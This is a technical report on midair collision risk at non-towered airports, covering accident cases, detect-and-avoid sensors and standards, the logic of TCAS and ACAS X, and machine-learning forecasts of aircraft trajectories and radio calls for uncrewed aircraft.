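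In AOPA's *accident analysis* from the early 2000s, 78 percent of collisions near airports happened at non-towered ones. Most airports have no tower, so this figure doesn't show that they are more dangerous. A fair comparison would need a rate per landing, which none of these sources gives, perhaps because non-towered airports have no controller to count landings. Multiplying eight collisions a year by the 59 percent that happen near airports, and then by the 78 percent of those at airports without a tower, suggests roughly four a year at American non-towered airports. This estimate is crude because the percentages come from different decades.

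The same AOPA analysis reports that only 5 percent of collisions were head-on. In 82 percent, a faster aircraft ran into a slower one from behind. Overtaking gives the pilots more time than a head-on approach does, but the pilot in front can't see behind, and the pilot behind has to pick out a small shape that may be below the nose and against the ground. Radio calls don't reliably prevent these accidents either. Wanttaja found 27 collisions in which both pilots had definitely been announcing their positions, and only nine that involved an aircraft without a radio. (The true number with calls on both sides may be higher, because investigators often can't establish what pilots who died had said.)

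### Watsonville, August 2022

Three people died when two airplanes collided at Watsonville, California, on August 18, 2022. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a clear afternoon with ten miles of visibility. A pilot with 111 hours of experience was practicing landings on runway 20 in a Cessna 152, a two-seat trainer, and announcing most legs of the pattern. The pilot of a Cessna 340, a much faster twin-engine airplane carrying one passenger, called from ten miles out and said he would fly straight in to the same runway.

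The 152's pilot called crosswind and then downwind. The 340's pilot called three miles out, and the 152's pilot called his turn onto left base. About 19 seconds later, the 340's pilot reported that he was one mile from the airport and looking for the traffic on base. The 152's pilot answered that he could see the 340 behind him. About 13 seconds after that, he announced that he was going around "because you are coming at me pretty quick man." A witness flying overhead saw the 340 try to turn right and hit the 152 with its wing. The two aircraft were about 150 feet above the ground.

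The 340 had flown the whole approach at about 180 knots, and its wheels and flaps were still up. An FAA handbook that the NTSB quotes recommends 80 to 90 knots in the pattern for high-performance airplanes with retractable wheels. At 180 knots an airplane covers the last three miles in one minute, half the time it takes at 90. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the 340 pilot's failure to see and avoid the 152, but it did not rule on which airplane had the right of way.

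Most of the usual safeguards were in place at Watsonville. The weather was good, both pilots were on the right frequency and making calls, and both airplanes' tracks appear in the ADS-B records. The 152's pilot had the 340 in sight but seems to have misjudged its speed, which is hard to judge by eye when an airplane is approaching almost directly. A computer receiving the 340's ADS-B signal could have read its speed from miles away.

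### Close calls

Pilots also send NASA confidential reports of incidents that end without a collision. These reports show how things go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen. NASA doesn't verify them, and its *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2018) describes its collection on non-towered airports as "a sampling."

In one report from NASA's *Non-Towered Airport Hazards* (2025), the crew of a DC-3, a large propeller airliner from the 1930s, had lined up to take off when the airport manager warned them that an aircraft was landing from the other end of the runway. They called it three times and got no answer. When it was about 300 feet up and still coming, the captain steered off the runway into the gravel. The student and instructor in the other airplane, a Cessna 172, were on the wrong frequency and apparently never noticed the DC-3. In another report,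 a regional jet's crew landing after midnight had also selected the wrong frequency. They heard nothing, which seemed normal for the hour, and came out of the cloud to find snowplows on the runway.

*Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the radio calls from a near miss at Half Moon Bay, California, that began much like the Watsonville accident. A pilot on downwind said he would turn base after the traffic on short final. Forty seconds later he turned in front of an airplane two miles out on a straight-in approach. The pilot of that airplane warned that he would have to go around, and the first airplane moved off to the right. The researchers treat the straight-in calls as coming from one aircraft, but calls six seconds apart give distances of both four and seven miles from the runway, so there were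 probably two. If so, the pilot on downwind did wait for the airplane he had mentioned, but didn't notice the one behind it.

### Sensors in place of eyes

Detect-and-avoid systems can use several kinds of sensor, and each misses different aircraft. The ranges in this table are approximate and depend heavily on the equipment and the size of the other aircraft.

| Sensor | Typical range | Measures well | Misses or struggles with |
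|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Tens of miles | Position, height and speed | Aircraft that don't broadcast, or broadcast a wrong position |
| Transponder interrogation | Ten miles or more | Distance and height | Aircraft without a transponder; direction is imprecise |
| Radar small enough for a light aircraft | A few miles | Distance and closing speed | Small, slow aircraft low against the ground |
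| Cameras | A mile or two for a light airplane | Direction | Anything behind cloud, haze or glare; distance is hard to judge |

A transponder is a radio that replies automatically when a radar or another aircraft sends it a signal. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude. Katz and colleagues explain that collision-avoidance systems have to check an ADS-B position against a transponder reply before acting on the position. They suggest using radar and cameras to detect gliders, ultralights and other aircraft that may have neither ADS-B nor a transponder.

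A camera, like the eye, has difficulty picking out distant aircraft. In an image 4,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a Cessna 172 a mile away has a wingspan of about 23 pixels and a fuselage two or three pixels wide. At three miles, the fuselage is less than one pixel wide. But a camera covers its whole field of view at once, while a pilot has to scan, gets tired and looks down to read checklists.

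The software combines these measurements into a track for each aircraft. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems described below, first builds separate tracks from each sensor, then matches those that belong to the same aircraft and uses the best one.

How well such a system should perform depends on the size of the aircraft carrying it. Underhill and colleagues examined a standard for smaller drones that allows them to fail to prevent 30 percent of near midair collisions when the other aircraft has no ADS-B. Every simulated pair of human pilots did better than that in legal weather. The researchers still consider the standard safe because they estimate that a small drone passing within 500 feet of an airplane has at most a 0.1 percent chance of hitting it, compared with 2.5 percent for two ordinary airplanes. The higher figure applies to an uncrewed Caravan, so if it only met the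 30 percent standard, its risk of collision would be slightly above the worst of the human results.

### Where aircraft don't have to broadcast

ADS-B is the best of these sensors when the other aircraft has a transmitter. According to the FAA's summary, the United States requires one in the airspace around major airports (classes B and C), at 18,000 feet and above, and in class E airspace above 10,000 feet, except within 2,500 feet of the ground. The rule also applies near the country's largest hubs. Elsewhere, an airplane flying a 1,000-foot pattern at a non-towered airport doesn't need a transmitter. Many aircraft built without an electrical system, such as antique airplanes, are exempt from much of the rule.

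Congress may soon require many aircraft to carry ADS-B In receivers. Legislators proposed the ROTOR Act after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that by mid-November 2026, House and Senate negotiators had settled the bill's ADS-B terms but were still discussing the parts on military aviation. In December, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) announced that four congressional committees had agreed on the whole bill, but it had not become law as of early that month. It would require ADS-B In on every aircraft that already has to broadcast, including military ones, according to *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026). *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives the deadline as 2031.

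The requirement would help pilots see aircraft that already broadcast their positions. According to the FAA's circular, the NTSB estimated that ADS-B alerts would have given at least 20 seconds of warning in most of the recent collisions it studied, and 30 to 39 seconds in a 2019 collision between sightseeing aircraft in Alaska. An uncrewed freighter at a small airport would still need radar or cameras to find airplanes without transmitters, because an ADS-B receiver cannot detect them.

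### Putting a number on "well clear"

The law leaves a human pilot to judge what "well clear" means, but software needs a specific distance. That distance usually comes from the DO-365 series of standards for detect-and-avoid systems, published by RTCA, an American standards organization.

The definition starts with the horizontal distance between two aircraft, r, and the speed at which that distance is shrinking, c. Dividing r by c gives the time until they would meet, which engineers call tau. Plain tau is misleading when one aircraft drifts slowly toward another. At 5,000 feet apart and closing at 20 feet per second, tau is more than four minutes, although the aircraft are already close and a small turn could bring them together quickly. Modified tau corrects for this by including a minimum distance, D:

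τmod = (r² − D²) / (r × c) when r is greater than D

τmod = 0 when r is D or less

With D at 4,000 feet, modified tau in this example is 90 seconds. It reaches zero as soon as the aircraft are within D of each other, however slowly they are closing.

The standard also uses the predicted miss distance, m, which is how far apart the aircraft will be at their closest if both keep flying straight at constant speed. If s is the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other and v is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes after a time t, and m follows from it:

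t = −(s · v) / |v|²

m = |s + t v|

If t comes out negative, the aircraft are already moving apart, and m is simply their present distance.

Two aircraft are too close horizontally when m is no more than D and modified tau is no more than a time limit, T. They are too close vertically when their heights differ by no more than H. They lose well clear only when both are true at once, as *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) and *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) explain. (*Plan-and-Avoid* also points out that a definition like this assumes exact positions, so a real system has to allow for sensor errors.)

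| | Horizontal distance (D) | Time limit (T) | Height difference (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well clear, en route | 4,000 ft | 35 seconds | 450 ft |
| Well clear, terminal area | 1,500 ft | None | 450 ft |
| Near midair collision | 500 ft | None | 100 ft |

*Comparing the Performance of Traffic Coordination Methods for Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2021) also uses 4,000 feet. The values shown for the terminal area, the airspace around an airport, are the ones engineers usually cite from later editions of the standard.

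With the en-route values, the two airplanes flying head-on at 90 knots are no longer well clear of each other once they are about two nautical miles apart, 39 seconds before they would meet. For a Caravan at 120 knots meeting a Cessna 340 at 180, this happens at about three miles. To turn in time, the system has to detect the other aircraft from even farther away, so a camera that finds light airplanes at one or two miles is not enough by itself.

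These values don't work in a traffic pattern. Suppose one airplane has just taken off and is climbing through 700 feet while another flies the opposite way on a downwind leg at 1,000 feet. They pass half a nautical mile (3,038 feet) apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically. Both distances are below the en-route limits, so the airplanes have lost well clear, although both pilots would consider the pass normal. A system using these limits would raise an alarm on almost every circuit at a busy field. If it acted on the alarms, the aircraft would keep turning away and might never land. With the terminal values, 3,038 feet is about twice the minimum, so the system raises no alarm.

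The smaller distance has drawbacks too. Without a time limit, two airplanes closing head-on at 180 knots still count as well clear until five seconds before they collide. A useful system therefore has to predict the loss of well clear and warn of it in advance. The smaller distance also counts an airplane waiting beside the runway as too close to every aircraft that lands, because it is within 1,500 feet of that aircraft and less than 450 feet below it. The software therefore has to ignore aircraft on the ground, except one that has just rolled onto the runway.

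The distances pilots accept overlap with these numbers. In the General Aviation News account, the pilot who saw "lots of room" was perhaps 1,500 feet ahead of the other airplane, which would be right at the terminal limit.

### How collision-avoidance systems choose a maneuver

If two aircraft get too close anyway, the last layer of protection is a collision-avoidance system, which works mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. Airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in a straight line and checks how soon and how closely they will pass. If there is a danger, it predicts what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then advises the gentlest maneuver in that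 direction that gives enough separation.

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its advice. But its many hand-written rules are difficult to adjust, and it gives too many unnecessary alerts where aircraft fly close together by sight, as they do in a traffic pattern.

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) replaces most of those rules with a large table of scores computed in advance. In the version for vertical maneuvers, the table scores each possible piece of advice for every combination of five variables: the height difference, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

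A computer fills in the table using a method called dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backward. A collision carries a very large penalty. Giving, strengthening or reversing advice carries a small one, because pilots who get needless alerts learn to ignore the system. At each earlier step, for each possible piece of advice, the computer estimates the probability of each situation that could follow and averages the penalties. It repeats this until it reaches situations far enough ahead of a collision that no advice is needed.

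In flight, the aircraft only has to look up the answer in the table. Since its sensors aren't exact, ACAS X considers several possible positions for the other aircraft, weights each by its probability, and picks the advice with the best average score. If the two aircraft are level with each other and still some distance apart, it may be best to wait, because it isn't yet clear which will end up higher. If a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help, the table contains no advice.

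The version for large uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also recommend turns, because these aircraft often can't climb as quickly as an airliner. (Researchers have compressed its tables into neural networks, which makes it necessary to verify that a network still gives safe advice.)

### Escaping in a crowded pattern

Descending to avoid another aircraft is unsafe near the ground. ACAS X penalizes descend advisories at low altitude to discourage them, whereas TCAS stops issuing them below about 1,100 feet above the ground and stops giving any avoidance advice below about 1,000 feet. An airplane in a standard pattern spends nearly all its time at or below 1,000 feet, so even if every aircraft at the airport had TCAS, it would provide little more than a warning of nearby traffic.

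Turning is not much easier. Suppose an uncrewed Caravan on final at 120 knots turns left to avoid an airplane that has cut in front of it. At three degrees per second, a common rate of turn, it takes 30 seconds to turn 90 degrees and ends up about 0.64 nautical miles left of the runway centerline. In a left-hand pattern, it would then be near the downwind leg and pointing straight across it, possibly at pattern height if it had also climbed. A right turn would avoid the downwind leg, but not an airplane flying a base leg from the other side or a helicopter using its own pattern there.

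*Comparing the Performance of Traffic Coordination Methods for Advanced Aerial Mobility* describes this kind of chain reaction in a simulation of several aircraft using detect-and-avoid software. One aircraft turned to avoid another, and its turn led to a conflict between two of the others. One of those then had to turn away from a fourth. The aircraft got past each other, but they needed room to do so, and there is less of it around a runway.

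Two aircraft can also choose escape maneuvers that cancel out. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) points out that if both climb, they are no better off, and concludes that encounters with several aircraft remain a problem if the aircraft don't coordinate. TCAS and ACAS X solve this for pairs of equipped aircraft by having one choose first. It sends the other a message such as "do not climb," and the other has to choose a compatible maneuver. Most light airplanes don't carry either system, so an uncrewed freighter in the pattern would usually have to guess what the other pilot was about to do.

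When several aircraft are close, ACAS X scores each possible maneuver against each of them separately, then chooses the maneuver whose worst score is best. This prevents it from escaping one aircraft by turning straight into another that is already a threat. With equally close aircraft on both sides, it may recommend no turn. But this method doesn't account for how the other aircraft would react to each other or to the maneuver.

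The tests may also not represent a traffic pattern well. Designers check these systems in millions of simulated encounters generated from statistical models of real flights. Katz and colleagues explain that, for aircraft flying by sight, the usual models create each aircraft's path independently and then combine two paths into an encounter. That is reasonable for aircraft that meet by chance over open country. In a pattern, however, the aircraft all head for the same runway and adjust to one another, so their paths are closely related.

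The ACAS X table is based on a similar assumption, that any future change in the other aircraft's speed or direction is random, with no tendency one way or the other. This works well enough for the last half-minute of an encounter at altitude. But an airplane near the end of its downwind leg is very likely to turn toward the runway, and a system that treats a turn either way as equally likely will detect the conflict late.

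## Predicting where other aircraft will go

An aircraft planning a landing has to look about two minutes ahead, much further than a collision-avoidance system does. In the earlier example of two airplanes heading for one runway, the one on the downwind leg needed 136 seconds to reach the threshold. A Caravan arriving behind it has to choose early between following it, slowing down and going around. If the Caravan waits to see the other airplane turn onto base, it may have little room left to do any of these. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model for the San Francisco Bay Area, and the pilots consulted for it also named two minutes as the useful horizon.

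The simplest forecast extends an aircraft's present path in a straight line at constant speed. For the airplane in the example, this is exact for 40 seconds, until the airplane turns onto base. After two minutes the airplane is on final, a third of a nautical mile from the runway. The straight-line forecast puts it three miles past the threshold, still flying downwind, an error of 5.3 km. Assuming that an aircraft will keep turning at its present rate is no better. At three degrees per second, that forecast would have an airplane that has just begun its turn onto base fly a complete circle in two minutes.

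The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between an aircraft's predicted and actual positions at the end of the forecast. Researchers usually average it over all the aircraft in a test. Two-minute straight-line forecasts of real traffic at a small airport in Pennsylvania have an FDE of between 4.1 and 4.3 km.

### Recording the traffic at one airport

To do better, a program has to learn from recordings where pilots usually turn. In *Predicting Like A Pilot*, Patrikar, Moon and colleagues (2021) published TrajAir, which they believe was the first public collection of such recordings from an airport without a tower. They installed an ADS-B receiver at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, which has a single runway, and collected 111 days of traffic between September 2020 and April 2021. They added the wind from the airport's weather reports, converted each track to one position per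 second, and discarded everything above 6,000 feet or more than 5 km from one end of the runway. On a map, the remaining tracks form two lobes, one for each of the airport's left-hand patterns, with plenty of scatter around them.

*TartanAviation* (Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) extended the collection to 661 days and added a second airport, Allegheny County, which has a tower. Business jets, medical helicopters and flight schools all use that airport, and its tracks include more straight arrivals and departures. The new collection also contains 3,374 hours of radio recordings from the two airports, but only 478 hours are louder than radio silence, and only 150 of those come from Butler. All 3.1 million images come from cameras at Allegheny County, so there are none from Butler, the airport without a tower.

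### How TrajAirNet makes a forecast

Along with TrajAir, Patrikar and colleagues published a neural network called TrajAirNet. It takes the last 11 seconds of every aircraft's track, plus the wind along and across the runway, and forecasts the next 120 seconds. It measures positions from the end of the runway, so it can learn where airplanes tend to turn.

TrajAirNet first uses a temporal convolutional network to condense each track into a list of numbers. This network slides small filters along the track, and each result depends only on current and earlier positions. Another small network condenses the wind data into a second list, and TrajAirNet joins the two lists.

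Next, for each aircraft, a graph attention network gives every other aircraft a weight and adds up their lists in proportion to those weights. It learns how to set the weights during training. An airplane just ahead on the downwind leg can therefore count for more than one leaving the area, and the same network works for two aircraft or seven.

The last part has to predict several possible paths, because an airplane on the downwind leg might turn onto base or might leave the pattern. Petit and colleagues explain that a network trained to make a single forecast by minimizing its squared error will predict the average of the two paths, which an airplane may be unable to fly.

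TrajAirNet uses a conditional variational autoencoder to avoid averaging. During training, one half of the autoencoder compresses the true future into a few numbers, z, and a penalty keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve. The other half learns to rebuild the future from z and the output of the earlier steps. In flight the true future is unknown, so the program draws z at random from the bell curve, and each draw produces a different forecast.

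The network's output is a series of accelerations, s, which the program turns into positions, x, with this formula:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1) + s(t) × Δt²

Δt is the time step. If s is zero, the aircraft repeats its last movement, which gives the straight-line forecast. The network therefore only has to learn how pilots deviate from a straight line.

In one test, two airplanes were on the downwind leg, and TrajAirNet correctly predicted that the second would fly farther before turning, to leave more room. In another, it predicted that an airplane would join the pattern but did not predict the roundabout turn the pilot made first to let others get ahead.

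With several forecasts for each aircraft, researchers have to decide which one to score. The usual choice is the one that turns out to be closest. If there are A aircraft and N forecasts for each, the best-of-N version of FDE is:

FDE = (1/A) × Σₐ minⱼ |pₐ − p̂ₐⱼ|

Here pₐ is the actual final position of aircraft a, and p̂ₐⱼ is its final position in forecast j. Patrikar and colleagues used five forecasts, and TrajAirNet's errors in four separate weeks of data ranged from 1.4 to 1.7 km, about a third of the straight-line error. They also tried finding the most similar recorded track and copying what happened next, which gave errors of 2.0 to 2.7 km.

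### Predicting the destination first

*Social-PatteRNN* (Navarro and Oh, 2022) breaks the forecast into shorter pieces. Its network predicts each aircraft's next 20 seconds and uses the end of that path as a temporary goal. It then calculates the direction and distance from each aircraft's current position to all of these goals, so the forecast depends on where the other aircraft are heading as well as where they are now.

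The network was trained on scenes with at least four aircraft, using 40 seconds of track to predict the next 100. Adding the short paths reduced the best-of-20 error from 1.39 to 1.26 km. Adding the other aircraft's goals reduced it by only another 5 percent, to 1.20 km, even though other traffic should matter most in scenes like these.

TrajAirNet and Social-PatteRNN predicted unusual flights poorly. Most recorded flights at Butler follow the left-hand circuit, so the networks tended to predict one for every aircraft. When one pilot departed with a right turn, TrajAirNet predicted a left turn until the right turn had begun. *GooDFlight* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this example and presents a model that predicts possible destinations before it predicts paths.

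To build its training data, GooDFlight searches the recordings for earlier flights with similar tracks, groups the places those flights reached two minutes later, and adds extra copies of the rare cases. A network then learns to reproduce this spread of destinations. In use, it draws 30 possible destinations for each aircraft, and a second network takes the other traffic into account and keeps the 20 most likely. A diffusion model then generates a path to each destination by starting with random noise and removing it in ten steps, guided by the recent track and the chosen destination. The best-of-20 error was 0.40 to 0.48 km in the same four weeks, less than a third of TrajAirNet's.

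A newer model, *ASCENT*, does better with a simpler design. It shifts and rotates every track so that the aircraft starts at the same point and faces the same way, which makes all left turns look alike. It separately encodes the aircraft's real position and heading relative to the airport. It then predicts speed and direction instead of positions, and uses them to produce a fixed number of possible future tracks, each with a probability.

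| Method | Track used | Forecasts scored | FDE after two minutes, by week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 11 s | One | 4.08–4.31 km |
| Most similar recorded track | 11 s | One | 1.99–2.70 km |
| TrajAirNet | 11 s | Best of 5 | 1.41–1.72 km |
| Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues | 11 s and radio calls | Best of 10 | 0.69–0.71 km (two weeks only) |
| *ASCENT* | 11 s | Best of 5 | 0.56–0.62 km |
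| GooDFlight | 40 s | Best of 20 | 0.40–0.48 km |

GooDFlight had four times as many attempts as *ASCENT* and a longer track to work from, so its top place in the table does not show that it is the more accurate model. With the same track length and number of attempts, on the full 111 days, *ASCENT* has an error of 0.26 km and GooDFlight 0.39 km. *ASCENT*'s error on the full data nearly doubles, to 0.49 km, with 11 seconds of track and five attempts. That increase is larger than the gap between the two models under the same conditions.

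### What the best of twenty guesses is worth

A planner cannot use the best of 20 forecasts, because nobody can tell which one it is until two minutes later. Petit and colleagues published figures that show how much this matters. The FDE of their largest model is 577 meters when they score the best of 20 forecasts, 1,013 meters for the best of five, and 2,157 meters for a single forecast drawn at random. (These figures aren't comparable with those from Butler, because the Bay Area recordings include many fast airliners.)

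Much of that improvement would happen with any set of scattered guesses. Suppose a program scatters its guesses evenly over a circle with a radius of 3 km, centered on the place where the aircraft will really be. The average distance from the center to the nearest of N guesses is:

3 km × (2 × 4 × … × 2N) / (3 × 5 × … × (2N+1))

This comes to 2.0 km for one guess, 1.1 km for five and 0.58 km for 20, almost the same as the published series. Other tests of the FlowATC model show that it is far better than a random scatter, but the drop from 2,157 to 577 meters doesn't demonstrate this.

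The same problem makes it harder to interpret GooDFlight's success. Yang and colleagues found that a plain network had an error of 1.61 km, about the same as TrajAirNet's 1.58 km on the full data. Adding the stage that predicts destinations cut the error to 0.71 km. They concluded that earlier models had failed because they covered too few of the things pilots might do. That is plausible, and a planner does need to know that a right turn is possible. But best-of-20 scoring also rewards a model for spreading out its guesses, whether or not it gives each one a sensible probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and mention that even straight-line forecasts fanned out over a wide angle can beat neural networks on this score.

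Another proposed measure divides the spread of the forecasts nearest the actual path by the spread of all the forecasts. Lower is better, and GooDFlight scores 0.08 against TrajAirNet's 0.42. This rewards variety directly, but the score also falls when the other forecasts are farther from the actual path, so it doesn't settle the question.

A planner needs a roughly accurate probability for each possible future. If a model gives a right turn a 10 percent chance, pilots should turn right about one time in ten. Petit and colleagues tested this at 28 places in the Bay Area where traffic divides, using 2,329 passages left out of the model's training data. For each passage, they compared the aircraft's change of heading with the model's forecast ranges. The ranges meant to include 80 percent of outcomes included 81 percent, and those meant to include 95 percent included 92 percent. The model was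 therefore slightly overconfident about rare maneuvers, which are the ones a planner is most likely to be unprepared for.

More accurate predictions don't always come with better probabilities. The largest version of their model had a smaller displacement error than the smallest, but it gave a lower average probability to the aircraft's actual position at the end of the forecast. *ASCENT* also assigns a probability to each predicted path, but its published errors are for the path closest to the actual one, not the one with the highest probability.

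When there are several aircraft, the formula picks the best forecast for each one separately. With three other airplanes and 20 forecasts for each, a planner has 8,000 combinations to consider, and the score doesn't measure whether the best forecasts are compatible. The model might correctly predict that one pilot will extend the downwind leg, but only in a future where the airplane ahead has already left.

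### Errors as large as the safety margin

Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues compare these errors with the 1,500 feet (0.457 km) of horizontal separation in the detect-and-avoid standard for the terminal area. GooDFlight's average error is about as large, at 0.40 km. A planner that adds this error to the required separation must keep its aircraft 0.86 km from another airplane's forecast position. Some pilots fly their downwind leg only half a mile (0.8 km) from the runway, so the aircraft could not land while one of them was alongside the threshold. With TrajAirNet's errors, it would have to stay at least 1.9 km away, about the full width of a large pattern.

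Even that allows only for the average error, and most papers don't report how widely the errors vary. When Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues reran TrajAirNet to measure this variation, its average errors were 3 to 16 percent higher than the published ones, with standard deviations of 0.60 to 0.77 km. Their own model, which also uses radio calls, had an average error of 0.49 km on another week of Butler data. A quarter of its forecasts were off by less than 0.16 km and another quarter by more than 0.58 km. These errors, too, are for the best of ten attempts.

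Still, an error of 0.4 km isn't always dangerous. An airplane on base at 80 knots covers that distance in about ten seconds, so the forecast may have the right path but be ten seconds early or late. A planner choosing which airplane to follow can tolerate that if it is set to keep a minute between landings. An error of the same size sideways could put an airplane on the wrong side of the planner's path, but the FDE would be the same.

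The planner can also correct its forecasts as it goes. In the test with 11 seconds of track, *ASCENT*'s error averages 0.29 km over the whole two minutes but 0.49 km at the end, so the nearer part of the forecast is more reliable. *ASCENT* forecasts the paths of 32 aircraft in 17 milliseconds, and GooDFlight takes about half a second. A planner could therefore use a two-minute forecast to pick its place in the landing order, then revise the plan every second or so. It would still need a detect-and-avoid system working from measured positions to guarantee separation.

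### Traffic the recordings leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one runway, which Patrikar and colleagues called a major drawback of their own work. TrajAirNet and GooDFlight both use positions measured from Butler's runway, so at another airport they would predict turns toward a place where there is no runway. *ASCENT* also learns the runway's location from the data, so it would need retraining before use elsewhere.

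Even at Butler, the forecasts get worse outside the area the models learned from. *ASCENT* was trained on TrajAir, which stops 5 km from the runway, and tested on recordings from the same airport that reach farther out. The error was about 1.2 km, but it fell to 0.6 km when the more distant tracks were removed.

The 5 km limit matters most for straight-in approaches. An airplane flying one at 120 knots crosses the recorded area in about 80 seconds, which is shorter than a single forecast. The pilot's decision to fly straight in, and the other pilots' first reactions to it, happen farther out. A model trained on TrajAir therefore has little chance to learn about conflicts like the one that ended in the Watsonville collision, which began with a radio call ten miles from the airport.

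The recordings also contain few examples of pilots reacting to each other. Navarro and Oh divided TrajAir into 425,000 training samples and found that 70 percent contained only one aircraft and fewer than 3 percent contained four or more. This may explain why a plain network performs about as well as TrajAirNet, and why *ASCENT* has the lowest errors even though it forecasts each aircraft from its own track alone. Busy scenes are so rare that a model can be wrong about most of them and still have a low average error, so these results don't show that pilots ignore one another.

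The datasets also lack most aircraft that don't broadcast their position. TrajAir includes some of them, because ground stations in the United States convert radar positions into a form that ADS-B receivers can read, but this only works where radar can detect the aircraft. The equipment for TartanAviation started its cameras and radio recorder only when an aircraft with an ADS-B position came within 8 or 10 km, so it didn't record an antique airplane with no transmitter if that airplane was alone in the pattern.

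Aircraft missing from the data also make the remaining tracks misleading. When a pilot extends the downwind leg to follow a glider that wasn't recorded, the data show an airplane turning late for no apparent reason. A model trained on such tracks will learn that pilots sometimes turn late at random, rather than to make room for other aircraft.

In flight, an uncrewed aircraft's radar or cameras might not track such aircraft long enough to make a forecast. GooDFlight needs 40 seconds of track. Two airplanes flying head-on with a closing speed of 180 knots cover two nautical miles in that time, so if a camera first picked up the other airplane at two miles, the forecast would be ready only as they collided. TrajAirNet and *ASCENT* can work with 11 seconds, which would leave 29 seconds to act on the forecast. But their published errors were measured using satellite positions, and a camera estimates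 distance much less accurately.

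## Understanding and making radio calls

Pilots often announce a turn before they make it, so a radio call can reveal a pilot's plan before the aircraft's track does. Suppose three airplanes fly the same downwind leg at the same speed. One pilot plans to land, another to fly farther downwind to let a jet go first, and the third is leaving the area. Their tracks look alike until one airplane turns, but a listener may be able to tell them apart much earlier from their calls. To use these calls, an uncrewed aircraft has to work out who is speaking and what the pilot means. It also has to make its own calls.

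### What pilots say

A full call on the CTAF, the shared channel at a non-towered airport, gives the airport's name, the aircraft's identity, its position and what the pilot intends to do. In its 2023 circular, the FAA suggests that pilots first call about ten miles out, then when entering the downwind leg, while on it, on base and on final. They should include the aircraft's type, which helps others spot it, and give the runway's number instead of calling it the "active runway." They should also avoid the words "to" and "for," which sound like numbers. Pilots on an instrument approach should give their distance and direction from the airport, because a pilot without instrument training may not recognize the names of approach waypoints.

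Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues point out that in real radio calls, pilots leave things out, change the order and add filler words. Pilots might call the same airplane "N123AB," "Cessna 23AB" or just "Skyhawk," although its ADS-B signal always carries the full registration. In the recording from Half Moon Bay that Darrell and colleagues published, the only informative part of one call is "4-mile final."

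Other calls in that recording contain information that no track could show in advance. Before the near miss, for instance, the pilot on downwind told the others which traffic he was waiting for. Several pilots added "full stop," meaning they would land and leave the runway rather than touch down and take off again.

### When calls fail

Australian accident investigators call the combination of radio calls and looking out "alerted see-and-avoid". It failed in July 2023 at Caboolture, an Australian airfield with two crossing runways. ATSB's *Caboolture midair highlights risks of aircraft using different runways at non-towered aerodromes* (2025) describes how a Piper Pawnee returning to land on one runway collided with a Jabiru departing from the other. The Pawnee's pilot had announced his positions and his plan to stop before the intersection. The ATSB's final report (2025) concluded that,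 for unknown reasons, the Jabiru's pilot probably could not transmit or hear calls. Trees between the runways also hid the aircraft from each other, so the Pawnee's pilot had no sign that anyone was about to take off.

A misunderstood radio call can be more dangerous than no call. Fourteen people died at Quincy, Illinois, in November 1996 when a Beechcraft 1900 airliner landing on runway 13 hit a King Air taking off on runway 4, which crosses it. The NTSB's *Runway Collision, United Express Flight 5925 and Beechcraft King Air A90* (1997) gives the exchange second by second. The airliner's captain twice asked any traffic to "please advise" and received no reply. The FAA now tells pilots never to make "any traffic, please advise" requests, because anyone with a radio should answer a position call without prompting. On short final, the captain asked whether the aircraft on runway 4 was going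 to hold or take off.

The King Air's occupants did not answer. Twelve seconds later, the pilot of a Cherokee waiting behind them said he was holding for departure on runway 4. An automatic altitude alert in the airliner's cockpit drowned out the middle of his call, and the last words on the recording were "on the uh, King Air." The captain thanked him and kept going, thinking the King Air would wait. According to the NTSB, the main cause was that the King Air's pilots failed to monitor the radio or look properly for traffic, but the interrupted call contributed.

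The Cherokee's pilot had given his registration clearly at the start of the call, and it was not the King Air's. A computer with a list of the aircraft at the airport could have detected that the wrong one had answered.

### From a voice to a forecast

Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues at Georgia Tech built a system that works from such a list. It first turns the sound into text. Existing speech recognizers for aviation did poorly on these calls because they were trained on controllers talking to airline crews, and general-purpose recognizers did poorly with the noise and jargon. The researchers therefore gave gpt-4o-transcribe, a general-purpose recognizer, the airport's name, its runway numbers, common phrases and 50 example calls with their meanings. With each new call, the system adds a list of nearby aircraft from ADS-B, including each aircraft's registration, the names pilots use for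 that type, and its distance and direction from the airport.

A language model, Gemma 3, then uses the list to identify the speaker. In one published example, the choices are a Piper five miles north and a Cessna 172 three miles east, so a call from a "Skyhawk" to the east must come from the Cessna. The model can also output "unknown," which would be correct for an airplane without an ADS-B transmitter because it is not on the list.

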